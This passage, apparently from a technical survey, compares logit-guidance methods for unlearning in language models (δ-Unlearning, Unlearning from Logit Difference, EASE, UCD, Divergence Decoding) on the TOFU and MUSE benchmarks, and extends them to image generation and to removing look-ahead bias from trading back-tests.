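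| δ-Unlearning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 15.2 | 26.1 |

δ-Unlearning preserved much more of what the target knew about real authors, and it matched the retrained model's probability for the forgotten answers. But recall for the retained invented authors fell to 41.0, lower than with direct fine-tuning and less than half the retrained model's score. Questions about those authors closely resemble questions about the forgotten ones, so the trained copy probably changed its predictions for both.

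The advantage on real authors also depended on the loss. It was just as large when Huang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original predictions, with recall of 80.4 against 55.8 for direct fine-tuning. When they instead added ordinary training on the retain set, δ-Unlearning scored slightly lower, at 60.6 against 61.4. It also scored lower when they trained the models to say they didn't know the answer. Its recall for the retained authors was lower than direct fine-tuning's with all four losses.

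Training to decline questions had another weakness. The guided model wrote different answers when asked, and its recall fell to 36.3, but it still gave the original forget-set answers a probability of 91.5, almost as high as before unlearning.

Changing λ after training changed how much the guided model recalled. When asked about Hina Ameen, an invented author who writes about geology, the model reproduced the memorised answer at λ = 0.2 and gave the same fact in different words at 0.5. At 1, the value used in training, its answer changed to mythology, and at 2 it produced broken sentences. As λ increased, recall for retained authors fell at almost the same rate as recall for forgotten ones, so no value of λ separated the two groups well.

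### Unlearning from Logit Difference: a guide that remembers

Ji and colleagues reversed the training goals. Their guide, called the assistant, learns to remember the forget set and to have no preference among tokens on everything else. The method then subtracts it from the target:

guided logits = target logits − λ × assistant logits

Suppose the target completes "Isaac Newton was a famous" with logits of 5 for "physicist", 2 for "painter" and 1 for "singer". If the assistant has memorised a document about Newton, it might give "physicist" 5 and the others 0. With λ = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 times the assistant's logits leaves 1.25, 2 and 1, so "painter" becomes the top choice. For a question about Aristotle, the assistant should give every token the same logit, so the subtraction doesn't change the target's probabilities.

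This flatness replaces the second guide that DExperts needed to protect fluency. Eldan and Russinovich subtracted only the increase in the reinforced model's logits, which left out what the model already knew before reinforcement. Ji and colleagues subtract the assistant's whole output, so that output must be flat wherever the target should behave normally.

Its training minimises

(loss on forget set) + w × (cross-entropy from a uniform distribution on retain set)

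Both terms of the loss are bounded below. Once the assistant gives a forget-set token a probability of 0.99, raising it to 0.999 lowers the loss by only about 0.009, so the updates shrink, unlike with gradient ascent. The weight λ, which sets how much to subtract, must still be chosen separately. Ji and colleagues set it to 0.75 for TOFU and 0.5 for a test on Harry Potter, and used a filter to avoid errors when subtracting the logits.

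They also argue that the reversed goals solve the problem of a small retain set. A model trained to preserve everything outside the forget set needs examples of all of it. The assistant has less to learn because it only has to give flat predictions there, and it was never trained on most of that material. Training still can't guarantee flat predictions on subjects that neither set covers. In their tests, the guided model's loss on retained data outside the training sample stayed stable, and in the Newton example it still correctly answered where Geoffrey Hinton was born.

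The guided model's answer about Newton was less convincing. After ten passes through the data, it said that Newton was a fictional character. Ji and colleagues count this as successful forgetting, but a model retrained without one document about Newton would still know who he was, so the method removed far too much.

Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the target's 32 layers and its output layer, which together have just over a billion parameters. They froze these and trained fewer than 20 million added LoRA parameters. The assistant automatically shares the target's vocabulary. Each pass of training took less than a third as long as with negative preference optimisation. Building the assistant requires the target's weights, whereas δ-Unlearning needs only the target's logits.

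The next table gives the results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors from Llama 2 7B, where a forget quality above 0.05 is a pass.

| Model | Forget quality | Recall, forgotten authors | Utility | Recall, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 98.6 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 39.8 | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with training on retain set | 0.29 | 25.7 | 0.53 | 41.1 |
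| δ-Unlearning, gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| δ-Unlearning, negative preference optimisation | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.2 | 0.48 | 34.8 |
| Unlearning from Logit Difference | 0.48 | 42.6 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

(Both δ-Unlearning versions include a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set.)

Unlearning from Logit Difference passed the test and kept its full utility score. Recall for the retained authors dropped by 12 points, though Ji and colleagues describe the result as losing none of the model's utility. Other numbers in the utility score apparently offset the drop. With only two authors to forget, recall for the retained authors stayed at 98.3 and forget quality reached 0.99.

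In the Harry Potter test, Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 400 passages from the books and then tried to undo the effect. Unlearning left average accuracy on six general benchmarks at 66.9%. The overlap between the model's continuations and the real text was 9.0 before fine-tuning, 17.0 after it, and 4.6 after unlearning. Ji and colleagues take the low final score as a sign of effective unlearning, although matching the original model would have returned the score to 9.0.

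### What the assistant needs to see

Ji and colleagues expanded the assistant's training data using GPT-3.5, which wrote two paraphrased versions and two false answers for each question about an author to be forgotten. They added the paraphrases to the material the assistant should remember, and the false answers to the material on which it should produce a flat probability distribution. They tested each addition with 20 authors to forget.

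| Paraphrases | False answers | Forget quality | Recall, forgotten authors | Utility | Recall, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10⁻⁷ | 13.7 | 0.53 | 34.1 |
| No | Yes | 10⁻⁹ | 43.8 | 0.63 | 84.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.51 | 12.7 | 0.55 | 72.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 42.4 | 0.62 | 86.4 |

Without paraphrases, forget quality collapsed, though utility stayed high. Subtracting the outputs of an assistant that has memorised only one wording probably lowers the probability of only that wording, so the guided model still prefers the right answer when it is phrased differently. Without the false answers, the assistant seems to have learned what answers about authors generally look like, so subtracting its outputs also damaged answers about retained authors.

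This makes the method less automatic than it looks from the formula, since someone has to produce good paraphrases for each new forget set. The added text also closely resembles the test. TOFU's truth ratio compares a reworded right answer with several wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 supplied both kinds of text. A forget quality of 0.48 may therefore be weaker evidence of forgetting in general than the same score from a method trained only on the original questions.

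Ji and colleagues gave several competing methods the same extra data, and it made most of them worse. For negative preference optimisation with a penalty on the retain set, forget quality fell from 0.07 to 0.0001. That rules out the simplest explanation, that the extra data alone produced the good results. The comparison is still awkward, because the false answers about the authors a model is supposed to forget went into the retain set, where the penalty trains a model to preserve its existing predictions.

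### Why the two papers disagree about δ-Unlearning

Huang and colleagues found that δ-Unlearning worked about as well as direct fine-tuning, and sometimes better. In Ji and colleagues' tests, its gradient-ascent version was useless when the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors. Ji and colleagues couldn't find the official code, so they wrote their own implementation, and the two sets of experiments differed in several other ways.

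| | Huang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
| Small model for the two copies | Llama 2 7B | A Llama 2 chat model, size not given |
| Authors to forget | 10 | 2, 10 or 20 |
| Learning rate | Adjusted to match the retrained model's forget-set recall | Fixed |
| Length of training | 5 passes | 10 passes, reporting the one with the best forget quality |
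| Main measure of forgetting | Recall, with average probability and truth ratio | Forget quality |

The stopping rule is a better explanation for the failure of Ji and colleagues' guides than their size. With 10 authors to forget, the gradient-ascent version ended with a forget-set recall of 1.2, compared with 39.3 for the retrained model. Huang and colleagues stopped at 38.6, and their experiments with larger values of λ show that the model breaks down if the forgetting goes much further. Size seems an unlikely reason. Llama 2's smallest chat model has 7 billion parameters, so Ji and colleagues' guides were at least as large as their target, and a larger guide should be able to learn at least as much.

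Choosing the pass with the best forget quality could make this worse, because a model that produces nonsense can score well on that measure. If no pass comes close to succeeding, the rule may select one where the model has already collapsed.

The two papers agree surprisingly well where the amount of forgetting is similar. With two authors to forget, Ji and colleagues' gradient-ascent version had a forget-set recall of 44.7, a retained-author recall of 45.8 and a utility of 0.52. Huang and colleagues' gradient-ascent version had recalls of 39.6 and 46.1. They didn't report TOFU's utility score, but combining their nine published numbers in the standard way gives 0.51. With 10 authors to forget, Ji and colleagues got recalls of 37.3 and 40.9 with negative preference optimisation, close to the 38.6 and 41.0 that Huang and colleagues got with gradient ascent.

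The match isn't complete. A version that Ji and colleagues trained to prefer refusals had a utility of only 0.12 when there were two authors to forget, while Huang and colleagues' refusal training left most scores fairly high. The two used different losses, and Ji and colleagues' version again forgot much more, with a forget-set recall of 3.8.

The choice of measure accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Forget quality depends on the whole distribution of truth ratios, but Huang and colleagues reported only the average. For gradient ascent, the average was 57.9, about halfway between the original model's 49.5 and the retrained model's 65.6. A model that far from the retrained one could easily fail the statistical test, even with the right amount of recall.

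So δ-Unlearning can avoid collapse only if training is stopped carefully, and the stopping point is usually chosen using a retrained model, which real users won't have. Even with good stopping, its utility in these tests was around 0.5, compared with 0.62 for Unlearning from Logit Difference.

Later evidence on that second method is mixed. Qin, Wu and colleagues (*Distribution Preference Optimization*, 2025) tried the released code and couldn't get results comparable to the published ones. Although they were promoting a competing method, they used the published figures in their comparison instead of their own weaker ones.

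Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, tested both methods on several models. Their Llama 2 7B figures match most of Ji and colleagues' so closely that they may not come from new runs. Their results for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are more useful. With 20 authors to forget, Unlearning from Logit Difference reached forget qualities of 0.37 and 0.43 and kept utility at the original level. δ-Unlearning had utilities of about 0.03 and forget-set recall below 5, so these runs also overshot the retrained model by a wide margin.

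### Adding nearby knowledge back

Recall for retained authors fell in the Llama 3.2 tests too, from 79.1 to 61.2 for the smaller model and from 92.2 to 73.6 for the larger. Cong and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to overlap between the forget set and similar material that the model should keep. Their own method, EASE, adds a second assistant to correct for it:

guided logits = target logits − λ₁ × deletion assistant's logits + λ₂ × compensation assistant's logits

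The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it. The compensation assistant learns only those similar examples and is trained to make flat predictions on the forget set. What both assistants learned from the similar examples should then roughly cancel out, especially when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, as they were in most of the tests.

The choice of retained examples strongly affects utility. With 10 authors to forget, Llama 2 7B had a utility of 0.63 when the assistants used the 40 retained questions closest in meaning to the forget set, but 0.15 with 40 random ones. The method needs fewer retained examples than most alternatives. With 20 authors to forget, it used 400 of the 3,600 available.

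Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 prompts that each ask about one forgotten author and one retained author. On Llama 3.2 1B, overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.315 for Unlearning from Logit Difference and 0.245 for EASE, which they report as a 22% reduction in leakage. The retrained model, which never saw the forgotten data, scored 0.282. Unlearning from Logit Difference was 0.033 above that score and EASE was 0.037 below it, so on this measure the second assistant did not bring the target model any closer to the retrained one.

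## Unlearning with a pair of guides trained with and without the unwanted data

Ji and colleagues' assistant and Cong and colleagues' pair of assistants all needed special training to make flat predictions on certain text. A more direct method is to train two ordinary small models, one with the unwanted data and one without it, and use the difference between them, which cancels out what they have in common.

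Suriyakumar and colleagues published this idea in June 2025 as Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding (UCD). They take a small model that has never seen the forget set and fine-tune two copies, one on the forget set (the exposed guide) and one on the retain set (the clean guide). At each step,

guided log-probability = target log-probability − λ × (exposed guide's log-probability − clean guide's log-probability)

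Despite its name, the method is closer to DExperts than to contrastive decoding, because it steers the model toward one guide and away from the other.

### When a small pair is enough

As with fine-tuning, the formula is trivially exact at λ = 1 if the exposed guide is the target itself and the clean guide is the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that much weaker guides can also be enough. They assume that for every token

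exposed guide − clean guide = m × (target − retrained model)

where each name stands for that model's log-probability and m is a positive constant. Substituting this into the formula gives

guided = target − λ × m × (target − retrained model)

and setting λ = 1/m leaves the retrained model's log-probability. If forgetting would change the small model half as much as the large one, for example, λ should be 2.

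The proof is short because the assumption is very strong. In each context, the small pair's contrast has to be the same positive multiple of the large pair's for every token in the vocabulary, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, which the softmax removes. The proposition allows m to vary between contexts, but then λ would have to vary too, and UCD uses a single λ throughout.

Suppose the target gives the unwanted answer a probability of 0.86 on each of two questions, and the retrained model would give it 0.10. The small pair's contrast is the right size on the first question but half that on the second, perhaps because the exposed guide learned that fact less well.

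| λ | First answer (m = 1) | Second answer (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

No single λ is right for both. A compromise of 1.5 removes too much from one answer and too little from the other.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also consider a looser assumption, in which the ratio between the two contrasts lies between two bounds. They say that a suitable λ then approximately recovers the retrained model, but not how closely. If the bounds were 0.5 and 2, a token whose log-probability should fall by 4 could fall by 2 to 8 at λ = 1. Cong and colleagues give a more precise result for this kind of correction. If the error in an answer's log-probability correction is never more than ε, the answer's final probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the retrained model's. An ε of 0.1 gives a factor of about 1.2, but errors can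 accumulate over a long answer. With an error of up to 0.1 on each of 20 tokens, the factor could reach about 55.

### UCD on news articles and invented authors

The UCD paper says that the original contrastive decoding work set λ to 0.1, but 0.1 was the value of a different parameter, the plausibility threshold. The mistake did little harm, because Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried 0.01, 0.5 and 1.0 and got their best results at 0.5 or 1.0. The next table shows the MUSE news results for Llama 2 13B with two 7-billion-parameter guides.

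| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | about 0% | 46.2 |
| UCD, λ = 0.1 | 53.3 | 44.4 | −100% | 43.1 |
| UCD, λ = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | −99.9% | 45.7 |
| UCD, λ = 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 9.6% | 43.9 |

At λ = 1, UCD comes close to the retrained model on all four measures. The strongest competing method tested, negative preference optimisation with training on the retain set, scored only 28.8 on the forget-set questions and 34.3 on the retained ones. The verbatim and privacy scores are the most convincing evidence for UCD. The question scores are less convincing because the target scored about 44 with almost no guidance, already close to the retrained model's 38.

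At λ = 0.5, the question and verbatim scores had moved most of the way, but the privacy test still easily detected the forget set. The best λ was the largest one tried, so a slightly higher value might have done better.

On TOFU, Suriyakumar and colleagues report that UCD passed the forget-quality test with 10 authors to forget and had higher utility than the retrained model. They attribute the extra utility to contrastive decoding's general tendency to improve text. A more likely explanation is that their baseline model learned very little about the authors it was supposed to know. With 20 authors to forget, its recall was only 0.41 on the retained authors, almost the same as its 0.40 on the forgotten ones. Huang and colleagues also used Llama 2 13B, and both their original and retrained models had a recall of about 0.96 on retained authors.

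UCD raised recall on the retained authors to 0.54, and the probability of the right answer from 0.33 to 0.65. Its clean guide was trained on those authors and its exposed guide wasn't, so the contrast pushes the target towards the retain set as well as away from the forget set. Some of the gain probably comes from what the clean guide learned in that extra training. The results varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for recall on the retained authors.

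The largest test, which used 13-billion-parameter guides to steer Llama 2 70B, raises the same question. With UCD, the model forgot about as much as the retrained model, and its utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. But Ji and colleagues' retrained model had a utility of 62% with 7 billion parameters, so 45% is surprisingly low for a model ten times the size. The test does show that UCD can run at a scale where negative preference optimisation needed more memory than the eight available GPUs had.

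In one example of a close match, the models are asked to name an author born in Baku in 1970. The original model correctly answers Elvin Mammadov, while the retrained model and UCD both make up the name Leyla Qasimova. Most other methods also make up a name, but a different one.

### When there is no clean guide

UCD needs a small model that was not trained on the forget set. This was easy for the MUSE news articles, because the BBC published them after Llama 2's training data ended. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out the book half of the benchmark because they would have had to pretrain a new model without Harry Potter. A typical removal request is more like the Harry Potter case, since any small model trained on the open web probably shares much of its training data with the target.

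Their fallback is to use a model that has already gone through some other unlearning method as the clean guide. They combined this with a one-sided version of the formula:

guided = target − λ × max(0, exposed guide − clean guide)

(The printed formula omits λ, although the text describes it.) This version lowers tokens that the exposed guide scores higher than the clean guide does but never directly raises the others, much like the formula that Eldan and Russinovich used to make their training labels. Suppose the target gives three answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the contrasts are 3, 0 and −2. The full formula at λ = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.11 and 0.84, making the third answer, which the clean guide scores higher, by far the most likely. The one-sided version gives 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42, so the second and third answers remain equally likely, as they were in the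 target.

This substitution is useful when the clean guide is unreliable. In the next table, the substitute is a model unlearned by combining negative preference optimisation with training on the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 21.0 | 38.1 | about 0% | 46.2 |
| Clean guide, one-sided | 27.1 | 39.8 | −80.4% | 46.7 |
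| Substitute by itself | 1.0 | 28.8 | 64.6% | 34.3 |
| Substitute as guide, full formula | 1.4 | 25.5 | 63.9% | 28.1 |
| Substitute as guide, one-sided | 3.0 | 36.1 | 59.8% | 39.3 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues say the full formula improves on the substitute, but it moved both question scores further from the retrained model's. The one-sided version moved all four scores closer, though the privacy test still detects the forget set. With a proper clean guide, the one-sided version removes too little, and the full formula is better.

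### Divergence Decoding and its rank-based form

Merchant and Levy presented Divergence Decoding at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Its linear form uses the same formula as UCD. They add a different way of training the guides for TOFU, a second form of guidance based on ranks, and a procedure for putting the result into the target's weights.

The rank-based form has no λ. It ranks every token by how much higher the exposed guide scores it than the clean guide does, then bans the top k by setting their logits to minus infinity. The formula in the 2026 paper has a capital P where it should have a lowercase one, so as printed it would compare the clean guide with the target itself. In an earlier version of the work, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) wrote the same formula with the two guides, which also fits their description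 of the method.

They proposed ranks because the linear form is exact only if the small and large contrasts are proportional. If the guides correctly identify which tokens to remove but get the amounts wrong, a ban still works, but it can't lower a probability part of the way. In the three-token example from the first section, banning A changes the probabilities to 0, 0.73 and 0.27, even if the retrained model would have given A 0.42. Cong and colleagues prove a general version of this. For example, if the retrained model would give a set of answers a total probability of 0.42 and unlearning cuts it to 0, the two models' predictions must differ by at least 0.42 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions.

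The ban also applies at every step, even in text unrelated to the forget set. Small values of k do little damage when the vocabulary is large, but on TOFU, utility fell from 0.98 at k = 1 to 0.71 at k = 1,000.

### Results on TOFU

For MUSE, Merchant and Levy trained one guide on the forget set and the other on the retain set, as in UCD. For TOFU, they trained the exposed guide on both sets, to give the two guides similar amounts of training. This also fits the proposition better, because the guides are then small versions of the original model and the retrained model, so the contrast doesn't include a push towards the retain set.

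The target was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and the guides were 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. The task was to forget 20 authors. The scores come from the OpenUnlearning toolkit, and utility is measured relative to the original model.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
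| Divergence Decoding, linear, λ = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, ranks, k = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Method from *Who's Harry Potter?* | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning from Logit Difference | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| δ-Unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

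The linear form is very close to the retrained model in every column. The rank-based form scores higher overall than the retrained model, but only because the score increases when a model forgets more than it would through retraining. If the aim is to imitate retraining, the linear form is better.

The rank-based form's privacy scores are also hard to interpret. A banned token has an infinite loss, which would break the test, so Merchant and Levy gave the k banned tokens the logit of the target's kth most probable token instead. At k = 1 that is the highest logit, so the banned token ends up first or tied for first. This probably explains why the privacy score at k = 1 was 0.38, the same as with no unlearning.

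Merchant and Levy had an interest in their own method doing well, but they did search over settings for the competitors. Like Ji and colleagues, they found that δ-Unlearning produced plenty of forgetting but left hardly any utility. Their result for Unlearning from Logit Difference was much worse than those reported by Ji and colleagues and Cong and colleagues, which adds to the doubts about how easily others can reproduce that method.

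### Verbatim text and trigram guides

Results on MUSE were less impressive. Merchant and Levy report a marginal improvement over the best earlier methods on questions about the news articles, and weaker results on verbatim memorisation. A filter that detects the original text can do very well on the verbatim task, because the test prompts are taken directly from the articles. The linear form did slightly better on questions, and the rank-based form did slightly better on verbatim text.

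Very simple guides can also detect copied text. Merchant and Levy's trigram guides use only the previous two words and need no neural network, and their scores can be computed in advance and stored in a table. On MUSE, they prevented verbatim copying better than the neural guides did, while banning only one token per step. They did slightly worse on questions, where the best λ was 10.

The trigram guides' almost complete failure on TOFU is not surprising. A question about an invented author usually gives the name early, and the answer may come many words later. A trigram model that sees only "was born" has no information about which author the sentence describes, so it can't distinguish a birthplace that should be forgotten from one that should be retained. Merchant and Levy suggest using trigram guides to stop a model reproducing copyrighted passages word for word, which seems sensible.

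### Choosing λ without a retrained model

The best λ on TOFU was 1.5 with 1-billion-parameter guides and 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter ones. This is roughly what the proposition would predict if small models change less than large ones when they learn the forget set, since m would then be below 1 and rise with guide size. The next table shows how the scores changed with λ for the smaller guides.

| λ | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
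|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Merchant and Levy emphasise that a wide range of settings works well, but the overall score stays nearly flat from 1.5 to 4 because rising forgetting scores offset falling privacy and utility scores. The privacy score, the only one of the three that penalises forgetting too much, peaks sharply near 1.5.

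On MUSE, the best λ depended on the measure. With 1.3-billion-parameter guides, it was 0.8 for questions, 0.9 for verbatim text and about 1.5 for privacy. If the small contrast were exactly proportional to the large one, with the same m everywhere, a single λ would be best for all three. The differences are therefore fairly direct evidence that proportionality holds only loosely. They also make λ harder to choose in practice, because the privacy measure requires a retrained model.

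Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, offer a way to choose λ without one. They measure how far a model's predictions are from the ideal retrained model's, using KL divergence averaged over many inputs, and show that

distance after guidance = distance before guidance + average log S + λ × (clean guide's distance − exposed guide's distance)

S is the sum of the target's probabilities after applying the guides' multipliers but before rescaling the results to add up to 1. At λ = 0, S is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If guidance helps, the average logarithm of S first falls below zero as λ increases, then rises again. Dine and Furon use the λ at which this average returns to zero. A simple search can find it by running only the target and the two guides. In the three-token example, S is 0.85 at λ = 1 and 1.68 at λ = 2, and it returns to 1 at about λ = 1.36.

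Up to that λ, the guided model is on average no further from the ideal than the original was, as long as the clean guide is closer to the ideal than the exposed guide is. This condition sometimes failed in their experiments when the guides were poor, so their procedure first tests part of it on retained data and sets λ to zero if the guides fail the test.

This guarantee is limited, because "no further away" can still be far away, and an average over all inputs is a poor measure of the distance on the few that concern the forget set. Dine and Furon say that their theory covers UCD, but their experiments were on classifiers, so it isn't clear whether the rule would have found a value near 1.5 on TOFU. The theory gives another reason to train the two guides alike. A tighter version of the bound depends on the difference between the guides' errors, so two mediocre guides with similar faults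 can do better than a good clean guide paired with a poor exposed one.

A different problem arises when the target has memorised something almost perfectly. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block and Shakkottai, 2026) shows that guidance based on ratios can fail when the forget set is sharply concentrated and there are only limited data for estimating the ratios. Suppose the target has only two options and gives a memorised phone number a probability of 0.9999. A contrast of 3 between the guides would be substantial in most contexts, but here it only lowers the probability to 0.998. The paper's method flattens the target's probabilities before applying the guidance. With a temperature of 3, the same contrast would lower the probability to about 0.52. However, the temperature also flattens predictions that were fine as they were.

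### Moving the result into the target's weights

Running three models for every token is inconvenient, so Merchant and Levy also trained the target to imitate the guided system. This is ordinary distillation. The teacher is the target plus its two guides, all frozen, and the student is a copy of the target. For each token of the forget set, training minimises

T² × KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities

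where both sets of probabilities come from logits divided by a temperature T. A higher T gives more weight to the less probable tokens, and the factor T² stops this from shrinking the updates. The loss is zero when the student matches the teacher, so training has a natural end point, unlike gradient ascent. No second term protects the retain set. The teacher gives sensible predictions for the ordinary words in the forget set, and copying those seems to be enough to keep the student's utility fairly high.

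On TOFU, the distilled model scored 0.73 overall, slightly below the 0.78 of the system it learned from but above every competing method in the comparison. It also beat those methods with most of the learning rates and temperatures that Merchant and Levy tried. Good settings were harder to find on MUSE.

Merchant and Levy describe this as the first work to distill guidance back into a single model. Eldan and Russinovich had already done something similar in 2023 by fine-tuning a model on labels from a logit contrast. Their labels gave only the top-scoring token at each position, whereas the distilled model learns all of the teacher's probabilities. That should make it better at reproducing a partial reduction, such as from 0.86 to 0.10.

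Merchant and Levy also computed the gradients of the distillation loss, without updating the weights, to see which layers training would change. The largest gradients were in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models often store facts. They conclude that distillation changes more than the last few layers. However, the gradients only show where the first updates would be largest, so they are weaker evidence than examining the trained model.

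### Forgetting breeds of dog

The formula applies to any model that produces probabilities, so Merchant and Levy tried it on an image generator that builds pictures out of tokens, as a language model builds text. They randomly divided the dog classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a forget half and a retain half. They fine-tuned one copy of the generator on each half and used the copies as guides. Because the guides were the same size as the target, the test doesn't show whether small guides can steer a larger image model.

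GPT-4o-mini checked whether each picture showed the requested class. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared guided pictures of forgotten classes with unguided ones, and the quality column gives the share of comparisons in which it chose the guided picture. A share of 50% would mean no loss of quality.

| Guidance | Retained class present | Forgotten class present | Quality, forgotten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
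| None | 96% | 97% | – |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 96% | 20% | 38% |
| Linear, λ = 2 | 97% | 20% | 37% |
| Linear, λ = 5 | 96% | 1% | 31% |
| Ranks, k = 20 | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| Ranks, k = 250 | 95% | 20% | 20% |

Guidance almost eliminated the forgotten dogs and left the retained ones recognisable. But the pictures that replaced the forgotten dogs were worse, especially with the rank-based form. Merchant and Levy estimate that at λ = 5 a user would need two attempts on average to get a picture as good as the original, but a 31% success rate implies about three.

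They also compared collections of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two collections look more alike. At λ = 5, the distance between pictures requested as forgotten breeds and ordinary pictures of retained breeds fell from 30.1 to 25.8, so the generator was apparently producing dogs closer to the retained breeds. Pictures of retained breeds also changed somewhat. Their distance from the unguided versions rose from 18.2 to 22.8, although the judges saw little difference in quality.

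Without a retrained image model for comparison, we cannot tell whether 20% or 1% is the right amount of forgetting. The lower figure is presumably better for an artist who wants a generator to stop imitating their style, but other uses need the result to match a retrained model.

### Testing a trading strategy on the past

Analysts usually back-test a trading strategy by running it on historical data. A language model that has read about what happened next will seem better at forecasting than it is. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) calls this look-ahead bias, and notes that back-tested returns often collapse once trading reaches dates after the model's training data ends. In principle, a pair of guides can remove the model's knowledge of what happened after a chosen date. The exposed guide learns from text written after that date, and the clean guide from text written before it.

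Removing too much of the unwanted data's influence is as misleading here as removing too little. In Merchant and Levy's example, a reasonable forecaster would have given a recession a 20% chance. Suppose a model trained on text about the recession gives it 95%. If the guides' contrast is exactly right, λ = 1 brings the forecast down to 20%. At λ = 0.8 it would be 37%, which would still look suspiciously high, and at λ = 1.5 it would be 3%, which would look reckless for a risk that people at the time took seriously. Both 0.8 and 1.5 were the best settings on at least one benchmark.

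In their 2025 paper, Merchant and Levy tested the method on company takeovers, with Gemma 3 27B as the target and 4-billion-parameter Gemma models as guides. They asked the model which companies a given buyer might consider acquiring in the following year, and counted how often it named the company the buyer actually acquired. Both forms of guidance reduced this significantly. The linear form at λ = 2 lowered the model's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, only from 77.9 to 77.6, while the rank-based form lowered it to 75.1.

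The test was easier than a real back-test would be. Merchant and Levy kept only 41 of their 294 deals, mainly ones that the large model usually recalled and the small model usually didn't, because a guide that has already memorized a deal changes little when trained on it again, which leaves almost no contrast. Someone running a real back-test couldn't discard the events that the small model has memorized, which are likely to be the most famous. The test also had no retrained model for comparison, so a drop in correct guesses could mean that the method removed the memory of a deal or that it suppressed a guess that a good analyst would have made anyway.

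In a second experiment, Merchant and Levy asked Gemma to pick airline stocks, and it tended to rely on how Southwest and United had performed years earlier. They trained one guide on reports from 2014 to 2016, for Gemma to avoid, and another on reports from 2022 to 2024, for it to follow. Gemma's choices changed as intended. A back-test needs the opposite, to remove new information rather than old, but the experiment shows that the same approach can correct other biases tied to time.

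They also found that the method is sensitive to formatting. If the target is about to write a company name after "1." and the guides predict a bullet or a stock symbol there, the contrast between the guides at that token is mostly noise. To reduce the problem, they trained the guides on questions and answers written by the large model.

The cleanest alternative is to train models only on text from before a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. These models have no later knowledge to remove, but they are far smaller than the models analysts would like to test. In principle, two of them with different cutoffs could guide a larger model, which would avoid the problem of finding a guide that wasn't trained on later data.

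Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use no guide models. They correct a model's normal predictions by contrasting them with those it makes after a prompt designed to bring out its memories of the market. The strength of the correction depends on a signal of the model's confidence, so it varies by company and date. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large companies. For the most affected model, the correction reduced average returns in the memorized period by 67.1%.

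They also ran the method on 2025, a period the models had no memory of, so an ideal correction would change nothing. For the three larger models, the average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, stayed within 0.10 of its uncorrected value. Any back-test could include this check, since it needs no retrained model. It would show whether a method interferes where there is nothing to forget, but not whether the 67.1% was too much, too little or about right.

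## What guidance requires: shared vocabularies, access to logits and extra computation

When a separate model provides the guidance, matching the two vocabularies is often the first obstacle. The guidance formula adds logits token by token, and each logit belongs to a numbered entry in one model's vocabulary. Entry 509 is "ld" in OLMo2-1B's vocabulary but could be a comma in another model's, in which case adding the two logits would be meaningless. Methods that contrast a model with itself avoid this problem because they use only one vocabulary.

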